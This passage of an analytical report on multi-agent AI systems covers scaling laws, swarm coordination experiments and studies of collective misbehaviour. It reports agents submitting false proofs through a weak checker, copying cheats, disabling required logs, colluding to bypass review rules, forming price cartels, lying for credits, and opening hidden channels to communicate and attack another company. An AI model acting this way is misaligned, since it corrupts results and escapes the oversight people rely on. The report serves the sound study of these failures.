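| 10 | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| 30 | 1.7 | 5.9 |

On multiple-choice questions, thirty debating agents were equivalent to only about 1.2 agents. They were copies of one model and mostly gave the same answer before the debate began, so the debate was not the cause.

The table measures how varied the answers are, not how accurate. When Bertalanič and Fortuna measured whether the agents were right or wrong on the same problems, every condition had a hard ceiling. Much of the extra variety among agents that revised without debate therefore came from different wrong answers. The accuracy scores are more useful to a designer. Answering again raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points, and seeing the other agents' answers changed the result by at most 3 points in either direction. An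 agent could get most of the benefit commonly credited to debate by reconsidering the question on its own.

The law matched all 44 combinations of model, task and condition with an R² above 0.99. This is a much easier test than Kim and colleagues' because it fits a separate smooth curve to each combination instead of predicting success across different tasks. In a better test, Bertalanič and Fortuna fitted the law's two numbers to results from teams of two, three and five agents, then predicted the results for teams of seven to thirty. The average error was at most 12 per cent, compared with at least 31 per cent for an ordinary power law. For this kind of team, a designer can run a cheap pilot with a few agents to learn whether a larger team is worth having.

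They also offer an account of the interaction that explains the ceiling. Suppose an agent that disagrees with the most common answer sees *k* colleagues in each of τ rounds, and adopts that answer with probability α for each colleague who holds it. If most agents already agree, the share of disagreement left at the end is about

(1 − α)^(*k*τ)

With an α of 0.1, about 53 per cent of the original disagreement remains whether each agent sees two colleagues in each of three rounds or six colleagues in one round. The expression does not include the number of agents, so enlarging the team does not preserve variety. The derivation assumes that no agent abandons the most common answer, but experiments with different numbers of colleagues and rounds came close to the prediction. The expression is more than a fitted rule, because a designer can use it to work out beforehand that trading rounds for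 colleagues won't help.

### Copies of one model

In most of these teams, all the agents run the same model. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studies a simple version of such teams. Between one and eight agents, each with its own personality and field of expertise, speak in turn for three rounds, and the agent that spoke first writes the answer. Teams running models with 7 or 8 billion parameters did worse as agents were added, while those running models with 70 or 72 billion often improved at first and then declined.

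More agents also make the conversation longer, and language models perform poorly on long texts. To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues padded every conversation to the same length with neutral filler. Scores still rose and then fell as agents were added. In abstract algebra, Qwen2.5-72B scored 60.8 per cent with two agents, 72.5 with four and 64.7 with eight. They conclude that the fall comes from problems with coordination rather than length. But each subject had only 17 questions, which the teams answered three times, so the drop from four agents to eight is a difference of four answers out of 51.

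Their general rule is that performance rises and then falls in any team whose model is capable enough. This is partly true by definition, because they count a model as capable enough only if some teams at least match the single agent. Their finding that small models gain nothing is also hard to reconcile with the Stanford result that teams help weak models most. Perhaps teams help only if the model is good enough to follow a discussion but not so good that it hardly needs one. No one can yet calculate where a new model will fall in that range without running it.

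Mixing models is an obvious remedy for agents that think alike. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that an equal mixture of three small models was the only change they tried that raised the ceiling. destinationCRM's *How Many AI Agents Are Too Many?* describes research by NTT Research and Harvard in which teams of complementary models also beat teams built from a single model, and very large teams split into camps. On BrowseComp-Plus, Kim and colleagues found that mixed teams with an orchestrator scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams made up entirely of the stronger model, while debating teams gained 2 points from mixing. Variety seems to help when agents answer the same question and vote, but in a centralised team each agent does a different part of the work, and a weak agent can spoil it.

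A mixed team also has to recognise which member to trust. Infobae's *Los equipos de agentes de IA logran más resultados que uno solo* (2026) summarises a study from Emory and Stanford in which teams failed to match their most capable member even when the researchers told them who it was. The teams tended to compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's, and larger teams did so more.

### From ten agents to ten thousand

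The swarms that AI companies ran in 2026 were far larger than any of these teams, and the companies did not hold computing power constant. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that Anthropic tested teams of up to 100 agents for the Claude Opus 5.5 system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks. Going from one agent to ten brought the largest improvement, and adding more helped much less. After two hours, 100 agents were well ahead of teams of 10 and 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time, which suggests that the additional agents mostly produced the same result sooner.

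In September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents running an unreleased model had taken a few days to solve a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians did not independently verify the proof in the following weeks. In November, the Ukrainian outlet РБК-Украина reported in *Google собрала ИИ-агентов в команды* that a team of Google's agents had reproduced a computer check of a Navier–Stokes proof. The article did not identify the proof as OpenAI's. A computer check also confirms only that a proof establishes the statement someone entered, which may not match the famous problem.

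Even if the proof is correct, the run is little evidence of how many agents the problem needed. Noam Brown, a researcher who often speaks for OpenAI on this work, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he had no evidence that it took 10,000. A thousand might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI had not tried because runs of this size are so expensive. He gave most of the credit to the model and said he would not attribute even 10 per cent to using many agents. He had little reason to play down his own field, but his figure is an informed guess without a run by one agent or by a thousand for comparison.

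A paper that researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley, released that same month points the other way. According to Understanding AI, they compared several kinds of team with single agents that had plenty of time and resources, and the teams still scored higher on certain benchmarks. A team completed one task that a single agent never finished. If extra agents added only time, the single agent should have finished eventually. It may have failed because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, whereas a team can divide a long job so that each agent needs only its own part. The teams' advantage was greatest on long tasks where agents could check their progress along the way. It is unclear whether this holds beyond a few examples.

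### What a hundred agents buy

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, has estimated how much faster a swarm works as it grows. He borrows a formula that economists use for human teams, in which *n* workers finish a task

*n*^λ

times as fast as one. If λ is 1, a hundred workers are a hundred times as fast. Economists call λ the "stepping on toes" parameter, because it is usually below 1, as workers duplicate effort and get in one another's way. For swarms running GPT-5.6 Sol, Ord puts it between 0.5 and 0.7, which he considers much like human teams.

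A swarm of 100 agents would then be between 100^0.5 = 10 and 100^0.7 ≈ 25 times as fast as one agent. The gain in speed comes at a price, because the total work grows by a factor of *n*^(1 − λ):

| Agents | Speed-up if λ = 0.5 | Total agent-hours | Speed-up if λ = 0.7 | Total agent-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 times | 3.2 times | 5 times | 2 times |
| 100 | 10 times | 10 times | 25 times | 4 times |
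| 10,000 | 100 times | 100 times | 631 times | 16 times |

A hundred agents would take between 4 and 10 hours to do a job that takes one agent 100 hours, and the operator would pay for roughly 400 to 1,000 agent-hours. The last row extrapolates the rule a long way and is only an illustration. If the rule held at that size, a thousand agents would have needed three to five times as long as ten thousand for the Navier–Stokes problem, but they would still have finished in a matter of weeks.

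Ord's rule puts no ceiling on the gains from adding agents, whereas Bertalanič and Fortuna find one, and Kim and colleagues find that extra agents can do harm. These rules are compatible because they describe different things. Kim and colleagues divide a fixed amount of computing among the agents and measure how often they succeed. Bertalanič and Fortuna measure how much independent evidence a set of answers contains. Ord lets the amount of computing grow and measures how soon the work is done. A designer who combines the exponent from one setting with the computing budget from another will get a meaningless forecast.

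Speeding up the agents' work does not always speed up the project. If a third of the project's time goes on waiting for experiments that nobody can shorten, adding agents can make it at most three times as fast. AI research includes many such experiments. Brown does not expect swarms of agents to make AI research a hundred times faster any time soon, though he did not rule out a factor of three.

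The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that more agents speed up work but help much less with harder problems, where the gains shrink quickly and may stop. He doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would repeatedly make breakthroughs on the hardest problems. The Opus 5.5 results support him up to 100 agents, and the Microsoft and Berkeley results are a reason for doubt. Beyond 100 agents, he is extrapolating by a factor of millions, and he accepts that new evidence may change his view.

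The exponent could also change with the next model. Brown said that earlier reasoning models had learned to reason alone, and that messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents and gives them tools to message one another.

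## The same swarm with successive models: Anthropic's 2026 experiments

To learn whether a rule about teams still holds when the model changes, researchers have to rerun the same set-up with the new model. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes several such experiments on Claude, the company's family of models. The tests covered the Sonnet, Opus and Mythos classes, listed here from least to most capable. A higher version number means a newer model, but not always a stronger one. Anthropic rates Sonnet 5 below the older Opus 4.8, at least in cybersecurity.

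### Eighty agents writing one game

Anthropic had swarms of 10 to 80 agents write a text-based fantasy game for web browsers. Each agent had its own virtual computer, and the swarm shared a forum and a code repository. Every run lasted 12 hours and used one of five models: Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview or Sonnet 5.

The experiments used three prompts to organise the swarm. The basic prompt told the agents to form teams and work together. Another named the teams to form, such as programming, artistic direction and play-testing. The last made one agent the chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it.

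These prompts made little difference, and every version led to bad games, with baffling interfaces and steep learning curves. Kim and colleagues had found large differences between team designs, but their software enforced each design by controlling which agents could exchange messages. Anthropic set out how the agents were organised only in their instructions, which may be why it mattered less. Anthropic also averaged the three prompts together in its charts, so they don't show whether having a chief executive helped the agents combine their code.

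Since all the games were bad, the comparison between models uses two measures of how the agents worked. One is the share of pull requests that the swarm merged. A pull request is a proposal to add an agent's changes to the shared code, and two proposals that alter the same lines conflict until someone reconciles them.

The other measure is code sharing. For each file an agent worked on, one takes the proportion that other agents wrote, then averages over the files, giving more weight to those in which the agent wrote a larger share. Anthropic gives no formula, as *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, complains, but the description amounts to

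code sharing = Σ *s*(1 − *s*) / Σ *s*

where *s* is the agent's own share of a file and the sums run over all its files. An agent that wrote 90 per cent of one file and 10 per cent of another scores 0.18. One that wrote a tenth of each of ten files scores 0.9. A few small edits to other agents' files therefore do little to raise the score of an agent that mostly works alone.

The models fell into three groups:

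| Model | Pull requests merged | Code sharing (median agent) |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Few, especially in large swarms | Agents worked on the same files |
| Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview | Most | Very low, because agents kept to their own files |
| Sonnet 5 | Most | Higher, though still low in absolute terms |

In swarms of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but they closed few of them. The requests often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided most conflicts by hardly working together. Anyone who looked only at the share of merged requests would have concluded that these models had learned to cooperate. Gauci's search had a similar loophole when it rewarded small groups of robots for forming rings.

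### Finding security flaws together or apart

Agents looking for security flaws depend on one another much less, because if one misses a flaw, the others can still do their work. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and the same prompt, which asked them to find flaws in 15 open-source projects and review each other's findings. A separate agent decided which findings were new and valid. For comparison, Anthropic ran independent agents and assigned each one part of the projects' core code to search.

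With Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (about 9.9 per million), while the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million (about 3.2 per million). But roughly half of the swarm's findings were outside the core code, where the independent agents were not looking. Without those, the swarm found about 4.9 per million tokens, and Anthropic calls the two methods comparable. Anderson interprets the result the same way in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*.

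Both searches found the same 12 flaws, but the independent agents also found nine that the swarm's much larger search missed. The swarm's agents searched where flaws seemed easiest to find, built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Anthropic predicts that such specialisation will eventually beat uncoordinated search, but this experiment does not show that.

Changing the model had a larger effect on the swarm than on the independent agents. With Opus 4.8, the swarm found 41 flaws and, according to the LessWrong notes, the independent agents found 14. Mythos Preview found 6.5 times as many as Opus 4.8 in the swarm but only 1.5 times as many when working independently. The counts are not adjusted for differences in computing, but if the runs used similar amounts, tests on independent agents would have badly underestimated how much the stronger model improved the swarm's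 results.

### Why copies fail together

In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents running the same model started at the same moment, and 18 of them named their branch (a separate line of work on the code) "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a swarm to build something impressive, over half of the agents chose either a ray tracer, which draws realistic images, or a compiler that can compile itself. Although these agents could talk to each other, those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

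The agents need not have copied one another. If a model picks a particular name 60 per cent of the time, 30 copies that choose independently will pick it 18 times on average. A designer could measure that rate by asking a single agent the same question many times, as researchers did with the naming games.

Such a test has to repeat the same situation. Suppose a model makes a bad decision 10 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, 30 copies facing the same problem will make about three bad decisions, and the chance that more than half fail is a few in a billion. If the model instead always fails in one situation out of ten, all 30 copies will fail together 10 per cent of the time. Testing one agent once in each of many situations gives an error rate of 10 per cent in both cases, so it cannot show whether the copies will fail together.

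The harm this similarity does depends on how the agents interact. In another experiment, agents had to get their jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They set up programs that requested a place 30 times a second, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. One such program would take about 22 hours to send that many requests, but forty would take only about half an hour. A tactic that is harmless for a single agent can therefore swamp the system when every agent adopts it.

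A designer who knows that copies will act alike cannot predict from this alone what they will do. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does, all the agents settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered their rewards. In a pricing game, similarity helped the agents. Three to eight sellers had identical costs, so each could win customers by undercutting the others, and competition should have pushed prices down. Sellers with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and those without one still matched prices to the penny by watching the public listings.

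Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, because they will have different histories and will not all be Claude models. It also chose striking cases as examples, so they do not show how often such failures occur. Anderson thinks developers still underestimate these failures. He says many copies can go wrong together either because bad behaviour spreads from one agent to another or because something in a shared environment triggers it in each of them separately. He therefore recommends using a different model to monitor a group, ideally one from another family.

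A designer can also give the copies different things to do. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents running Opus 4.6 wrote a 100,000-line program that translates C code into machine instructions. Each agent claimed a task by creating a file with the task's name. While there were hundreds of failing tests, each agent could work on a different one. But when they tried to compile Linux, which was effectively one huge test, every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' work.

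Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler. Each test run compiled most of Linux's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler, so a failure pointed to a bug in how the new compiler handled that selection. Agents then ran into different bugs and could work in parallel again. Carlini needed to know that copies of the model would make the same choices when they faced the same problem, but not why they made them.

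### Facts that only one agent knows

A group can also fail because its members don't use what they individually know. Psychologists study this with "hidden profile" tasks. Suppose four people have to choose between two job candidates. They all know the same three points in favour of Ann, and each also knows a different point in favour of Bea. Each person sees three reasons to hire Ann and one to hire Bea, but if they pool their knowledge, they have four reasons to hire Bea and still only three to hire Ann.

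Anthropic gave tasks of this kind to groups of four agents, which discussed the options and then voted. It ran 400 trials with each model. Groups running Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 per cent for the other models. Choosing at random would have been right half the time, but the facts that all four agents knew favoured the worse option.

A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, whichever model it ran, so the agents could judge the evidence. Groups went wrong when agents either failed to volunteer what they alone knew or gave way to the apparent consensus, as people often do. Testing single agents with complete information could not have revealed the gap between Mythos 5 and the other models.

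Agents that readily believe a lone dissenter are easier to deceive, so Anthropic also tested how models handle lies. An agent made ten to fifteen decisions using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict a true report, but nobody warned the agent that a scout might lie. Newer models generally did better. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still got about 85 per cent of its decisions right, while the Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent. Mythos 5 did best at this task, which rewards suspicion, despite also doing best at the earlier one, which rewards openness to a lone dissenter.

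### Conflicting instructions

In another experiment, three agents running the same model each had to rewrite the same piece of server software in a different programming language. They could not all succeed, and at first none knew that the others existed. Anthropic ran this 120 times per model, for four hours each time, and sorted the outcomes into four kinds: one agent shuts the others out by force, all but one give up, all agree to a truce, or the conflict remains unsettled.

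Every model tested quickly took the others' work for deliberate obstruction and began to interfere with it. What happened next depended on the model:

- With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never settled.
- With Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models, most of the conflicts that settled did so within two hours.
- With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce. Sonnet 5 came second on this measure.

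The figure for Mythos 5 includes runs in which one agent first won by force and only later reversed this and made peace. Agents that reached a truce also did not necessarily do what their users wanted. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers abandoned their instructions. In at least one of these, an agent looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour its own language. In other successful runs, many agents explained the conflict and asked a person to intervene, which seems safer.

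### What one generation reveals about the next

A curve fitted to the falling share of merged requests for Opus 4.6, in swarms of 10 to 80 agents, would have been badly wrong for Opus 4.8. Adding the results for Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview would have suggested that agents can merge their work only if they keep out of each other's files, but the results for Sonnet 5 contradicted this. Ranking the models by ability would not have helped either, since Sonnet 5 is the weaker model in the one comparison above. In the fact-pooling task, scores of 17 to 36 per cent gave no indication that a score of 85 per cent would follow.

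Anthropic concludes that coordination does not follow naturally from greater intelligence. The results support this less clearly than the wording suggests, because Mythos 5 did best in all three experiments on lies, private facts and conflicting instructions, and was not among the models that built games. Sonnet 5 is the main evidence for Anthropic's conclusion. Anthropic also changes its training between models, so these comparisons cannot separate the effects of ability and training.

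The explanation of why copies fail together is more likely to hold for the next model. It depends on the agents having the same model and similar information, which remains true however capable the model is. A designer would therefore expect collisions in the next swarm too, but would need a new measurement to learn which branch name the agents prefer or how strongly. Anthropic does not compare models on this point, so the expectation is untested.

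An engineer who changes models therefore has to repeat the group tests, and can rely on few published results. Anderson found only two sets of multi-agent evaluations in developers' system cards: some basic ones for Claude Opus 5, and a simulated business competition called Vending Bench Arena.

In all the Anthropic experiments in this report, the company tested its own models. It also designed the tasks, chose the measures and decided which results to show. Many of those results are unflattering, which makes them more believable. But its newer models do best in most comparisons, and outsiders would need to repeat the tests to know how much that depends on the tasks chosen.

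### Populations that mix models

Anthropic's swarms each ran a single model. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) compared single-model groups with a mixed one. It ran five copies of a simulated town for 15 days, each with ten agents and the same roles, rules and set of more than 120 tools. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth used all four. The rules prohibited violence, theft and arson, and an agent could die by running out of energy or by a vote of the other agents.

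All ten agents survived in the Claude and Gemini towns, none in the Grok and GPT-5-mini towns, and three in the mixed town. The table shows the share of the agents' actions that were assaults, thefts or arson.

| Model | In a town of its own | In the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

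Akkil and colleagues work for Emergence AI, a startup that sells agent systems to businesses. Verdict reports the company's claim that agents that had obeyed the rules in single-model groups began to break them in groups that mixed models. Emergence AI's chief executive, Satya Nitta, concludes that safeguards within models can never be enough and argues for a separate layer of mathematically verified controls, so the company has a commercial interest in alarming results.

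The evidence for that claim is weak. The Claude agents committed three violations in 8,168 actions, and one agent committed all three. On another measure, they behaved better in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues used the town's accounts to confirm cases of deception, mostly agents begging for credits while hiding the ones they had. They found 18 cases in the all-Claude town and none by the two Claude agents in the mixed town.

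Grok's behaviour changed much more, and for the better. The Grok agents committed ten violations in 2,277 actions in the mixed town, compared with the roughly 105 expected at the rate seen in the all-Grok town. Akkil and colleagues attribute this to the influence of more law-abiding neighbours. But the all-Grok town lasted only four days, so its rate comes from a short and violent period, and the mixed town had only three Grok agents. Akkil and colleagues say that repeated runs had similar overall outcomes, but they give figures for only one run of each town. The experiment is therefore a reason to test mixed groups directly, but weak evidence of how they will behave.

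In September 2026, Emergence published a second experiment with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3. La Nación's *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma* reports that the Grok town again died out on the fourth day, while all the others, including the one running GPT-5.5, lasted beyond the halfway point. Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, reports that the company had also added shocks such as phishing attacks and misinformation, so the two experiments are not a clean comparison of model generations. Nitta told La Nación that he had assumed more capable models would be safer.

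## A research swarm that began to cheat and to object

In September 2026, Davide Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind published *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the researchers set out to see how 100 AI agents would collaborate on mathematics, not to test whether they would cheat.

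All the agents ran Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to the technology site tbreak, they had the same main instructions. Each also had a randomly assigned persona with its own field of mathematics. They had to prove 71 statements written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The statements included easy exercises, classical theorems and open questions, such as whether a number of the form 2^(2ⁿ) + 1 can be divisible by a perfect square greater than 1.

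The agents could post on a public board, send private messages and read a shared library. Whenever the automatic checker accepted a proof, the system added it to the library and locked the problem, so only the first agent to solve it got credit. Agents could send complaints to an address they believed was the organisers', but nobody read them during the run.

The instructions required genuine proofs and warned that any attempt to get round the checker would be detected and earn no credit. But only the checker enforced this. As Kumari explains in *Can AI agents police each other?* (2026), the checker did not fully verify that a submission proved the intended statement.

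### From 37 real proofs to 34 false ones

The run began at 11:18, and by 12:15 the agents had correctly solved 37 problems. Then an agent called prover-theta, stuck on a hard problem, found a weakness in the checker that let false proofs pass. It recorded the discovery in its notes as a breakthrough worth keeping for future runs.

Prover-theta's accepted files went into the library like any others. Agents that opened them to learn good technique worked out the trick and copied it into their notes, and some later shared it in private messages. By 12:43, about 27 minutes after the discovery, the swarm had "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

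Judged only by the number of accepted proofs, the swarm appeared to be improving. Its time per problem had fallen from about 92 seconds to about 48. The clearest sign of trouble was that it had supposedly settled every open question on the list in under an hour and a half.

Paglieri and colleagues sorted the agents into four groups:

| Group | Share of agents | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Used the weakness despite the instructions |
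| Converts | 5% | Held back at first, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to use it, and warned others, complained or proposed repairs |
| Unaware | 62% | Kept working on real proofs and never noticed |

Fourteen agents were therefore enough to use up every remaining problem. Of the 38 that learned of the weakness, 24 objected and 14 used it. These figures don't measure how honest the model is, because most agents ran out of problems before they had to choose. The groups overlap a little, since some of the 14 also reported the weakness and suggested repairs.

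### Why copies of one model took different sides

Copies of a model often fail together, as Anthropic's swarms did, but these copies encountered the false proofs at different times and after different experiences. One agent that began to cheat, prover-mu, was at first deterred by the risk of losing credit. When it saw other agents cheat without consequence, it concluded that the warning "now appears to be a bluff". Another, prover-nu, tried to compete honestly until cheating agents had taken problems it was working on.

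Losing a problem did not always lead to cheating. Prover-beta lost a difficult one, searched the library to find out why, and discovered that the winning proof was false. It told three other agents that they had been "swindled", filed complaints and stopped work until someone put things right. Prover-rho confirmed the weakness with its own test but didn't submit a false proof. It posted a warning on the public board, reported the fault and left the simulation.

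To predict this split from measured responses, a designer would have to anticipate that an agent might lose a problem to a cheat, then measure what the agent does next. They would also need to know how often agents in that situation protest and how often they cheat, and one run gives only a few examples of each.

The meaning of the objections is also uncertain. Prover-phi, which demanded that the organisers take credit away from the cheats and reopen the problems, guessed that the organisers had included the open questions to test the agents' behaviour. If other objectors suspected the same, some may have behaved well because they thought someone was watching. Agents doing real work might have less reason to think they are being watched.

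### One library for proofs, cheats and evidence

Every agent could read every accepted file, so the library spread the trick as well as good mathematics. This openness also allowed prover-beta to find the fraud. Private messages carried both the trick and prover-beta's warning. Prover-rho's warning on the public board named the general type of trick (passage quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 472*), so a reader could have used it as a hint on how to cheat.

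The case study shows that false proofs in the library preceded the cheating, but it has no comparison group, so it can't establish how much difference they made. In November, Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School published controlled experiments on this question in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026). Agents had to write programs that passed a faulty automated test. The rules allowed them to report the fault but not to get round it. When the shared record contained a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, 94 per cent of agents broke the rule, compared with 4 per cent when it contained only honest work.

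In one experiment, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats that an agent could see:

| Model | Broke the rule with no cheat in view | With one | With three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Most of the increase came from the first cheat. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, never broke the rule, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Whether one dishonest agent corrupts a group therefore depends heavily on which model the others run.

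Learning the method explains only part of the effect. When Vaid showed single agents a working cheat as anonymous code, the number that cheated rose from 4 to 12 out of 60. Saying that the code came from a teammate whose work had been accepted made no further difference. It is unclear why a cheat in the group's own record has so much more influence. Agents also copied cheats written by other agents far more often than those written by the experimenters, so a test that plants a human-written cheat may underestimate the danger.

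### Finding the messages responsible

*Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) presents a method for tracing a violation to the messages that led to it. In its main test, groups of agents prepared software for release under a rule requiring them to keep a log of their actions. They switched the log off in 503 of 2,400 decisions. The rate was 40 per cent when they had an incentive to switch it off and 13 per cent under neutral conditions.

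The researchers selected 485 of these violations, removed the messages that the method had identified and asked the agents to decide again. The violation rate fell from 98 to 9 per cent, and the share of correct decisions about whether to release the software rose from 20 to 79 per cent. When the researchers instead removed the same number of messages chosen by the strength of their individual effects, 49 per cent of the violations remained.

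This difference arose because several messages often had the same effect. In 61 per cent of the violations, the method classed the messages as redundant, meaning that removing one would leave others that could do the same harm. The DeepMind library probably had this problem too, since agents could learn the trick from any of the false proofs. Deleting prover-theta's first file after others had copied it would have achieved little.

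The method therefore partly explains the interaction, and the researchers could use it to repair a group without explaining why the model responds to messages as it does. But they had to see a violation before they could trace it. In a second task, in which agents approved refunds and requests for data, none of 1,800 decisions broke the rules, so there was nothing to trace. Results from one task are thus a poor guide to how often agents will misbehave in another.

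### Would institutional rules have stopped the cheating?

Paglieri and colleagues don't think repairing the checker is enough, because they expect agents to keep finding new weaknesses and to exploit them faster than people can fix them. They draw on Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how communities manage shared resources such as pastures and fisheries. In their view, the library is also a shared resource, and a swarm needs ways to settle disputes, penalties that grow with repeated offences, and rules that its members help to make. They call the outcome "a failure of institutional design, not of normative capacity".

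The case gives this proposal some support. Agents detected the fraud and protested without being told to, but they could not remove a false proof, reopen a problem or penalise anyone. Prover-mu's reasoning also suggests that seeing the organisers impose a penalty would have deterred it.

However, no swarm in the case study had such rules, so nobody knows whether they would have worked. According to The Indian Express, the paper suggests that swarms may behave less unexpectedly when they govern themselves, but the researchers did not compare a self-governing swarm with any other. The cheating recurred in independent runs, so it is unlikely to have been a fluke. But those runs all shared three faults: a weak checker, a rule that gave all the credit to whoever came first, and the agents' lack of power over cheats. Someone would have to correct these one at a time to separate their effects.

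Sharing credit among everyone who solved a problem would have removed the pressure on the converts, but it might not have changed the exploiters, who dismissed the rules from the start. A checker that compared each proof with the original statement, as several agents proposed, would have blocked this trick. Mathematics is unusually well suited to such a repair because a computer can check whether a formal proof establishes a given statement. No equally exact test exists for a market report or a medical recommendation, so institutional rules may matter more there.

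Self-government would also have had to work quickly. Agents would have found it difficult to organise a vote in 27 minutes, when 62 of the 100 voters had not noticed anything wrong. Letting agents delete proofs would have created another risk, because the exploiters could have deleted honest work to reopen a problem for themselves.

Rules had mixed results in other experiments. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, rule-breaking rose from 11 to 30 per cent after he planted a single violation, but warnings from honest agents limited its spread, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026). In another experiment, a reviewing AI rejected nearly every improper solution, but 59 of 172 agents still broke the rule. Strict review can thus keep out most false results without stopping agents from trying to cheat.

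Review by other agents can also fail. Rzeczpospolita's *Boty wchodzą ze sobą w zmowę* describes a study from Stanford and Georgia Tech in which pairs of agents checked each other's work. They were allowed to approve work only after seeing a complete log, but the logs averaged 5,289 characters and an agent could send at most 1,000 per turn. Agents that followed the rule therefore had to reject everything and lose a shared bonus, even though most of the work was correct. In 94 per cent of the task sequences, the agents colluded to break the rule.

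How the agents came to break the rule varied by model. Those running Gemini 3.7 Flash usually negotiated openly, whereas those running GPT-5.6 Luna tended to give in after their partner broke the rule and received the bonus. Pairs running Claude Opus 4.6 mostly decided to ignore the rule without discussing it. This is a problem for the DeepMind proposal to monitor the agents' communication, because a monitor that looks for agreements would miss such pairs. The rule was also badly designed, since no agent could both follow it and do its job.

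Rules can also fail because they leave something out. In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026), agents arranged a meeting for the people they represented. The researchers replaced one with an agent that answered promptly but kept making excuses, and it often delayed the meeting beyond the requested week. Nobody had specified how many people had to attend or who could postpone, so the honest agents had no rule that allowed them to go ahead without it.

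### Agents trained among other agents

Artificial agents were finding strategies that surprised their designers before language-model agents existed. In a hide-and-seek experiment that OpenAI published in 2019, two teams learned by playing against each other in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. Hiders earned rewards for staying out of sight, and seekers for spotting them. Over many millions of games, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, and the seekers learned to climb in with ramps. The hiders then learned to lock the ramps away. Eventually the seekers climbed onto boxes and rode them to the shelters, exploiting the simulated physics in a way the designers had not expected.

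Developers in 2026 also train language-model agents to work with others, as Noam Brown said OpenAI does. Anderson finds public information about only one kind of such training, which prepares agents to carry out tasks for an orchestrator. As in hide-and-seek, the developers reward a result and leave the agents to find behaviour that achieves it, and the agents learn in a setting that includes other agents. The hide-and-seek strategies were useful only in that game, but a language model that has learned to defer to other agents may do so wherever it meets them, including where its developers want it to work alone.

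In July 2026, OpenAI ran security tests on agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on another company, Hugging Face. The test design had not allowed for collaboration, yet some agents risked failing their own tests to gather information for the group.

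OpenAI believes that training agents to work under an orchestrator was an important reason they deferred to one another. This is plausible, but nobody has published a comparison with the same model trained without it. Anthropic has better evidence for a different effect of training. Claude lied, formed cartels and refused refunds in the Vending Bench Arena competition after Anthropic trained it on business tasks and on resisting hostile agents. When Anthropic left this training out for Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. Anthropic could correct the problem by knowing which part of the training was responsible, without having to explain what had changed inside the model.

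Anderson knows of no evidence that any agent in the July incident tried to report or stop the others. Paglieri and colleagues contrast hidden channels like the ones in that incident with their own open ones, where nearly a quarter of the agents objected. They argue that denying agents a legitimate channel only encourages them to build an unmonitored one. An incident in June supports this. Agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's left about 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki, although they were supposed only to read the internet.

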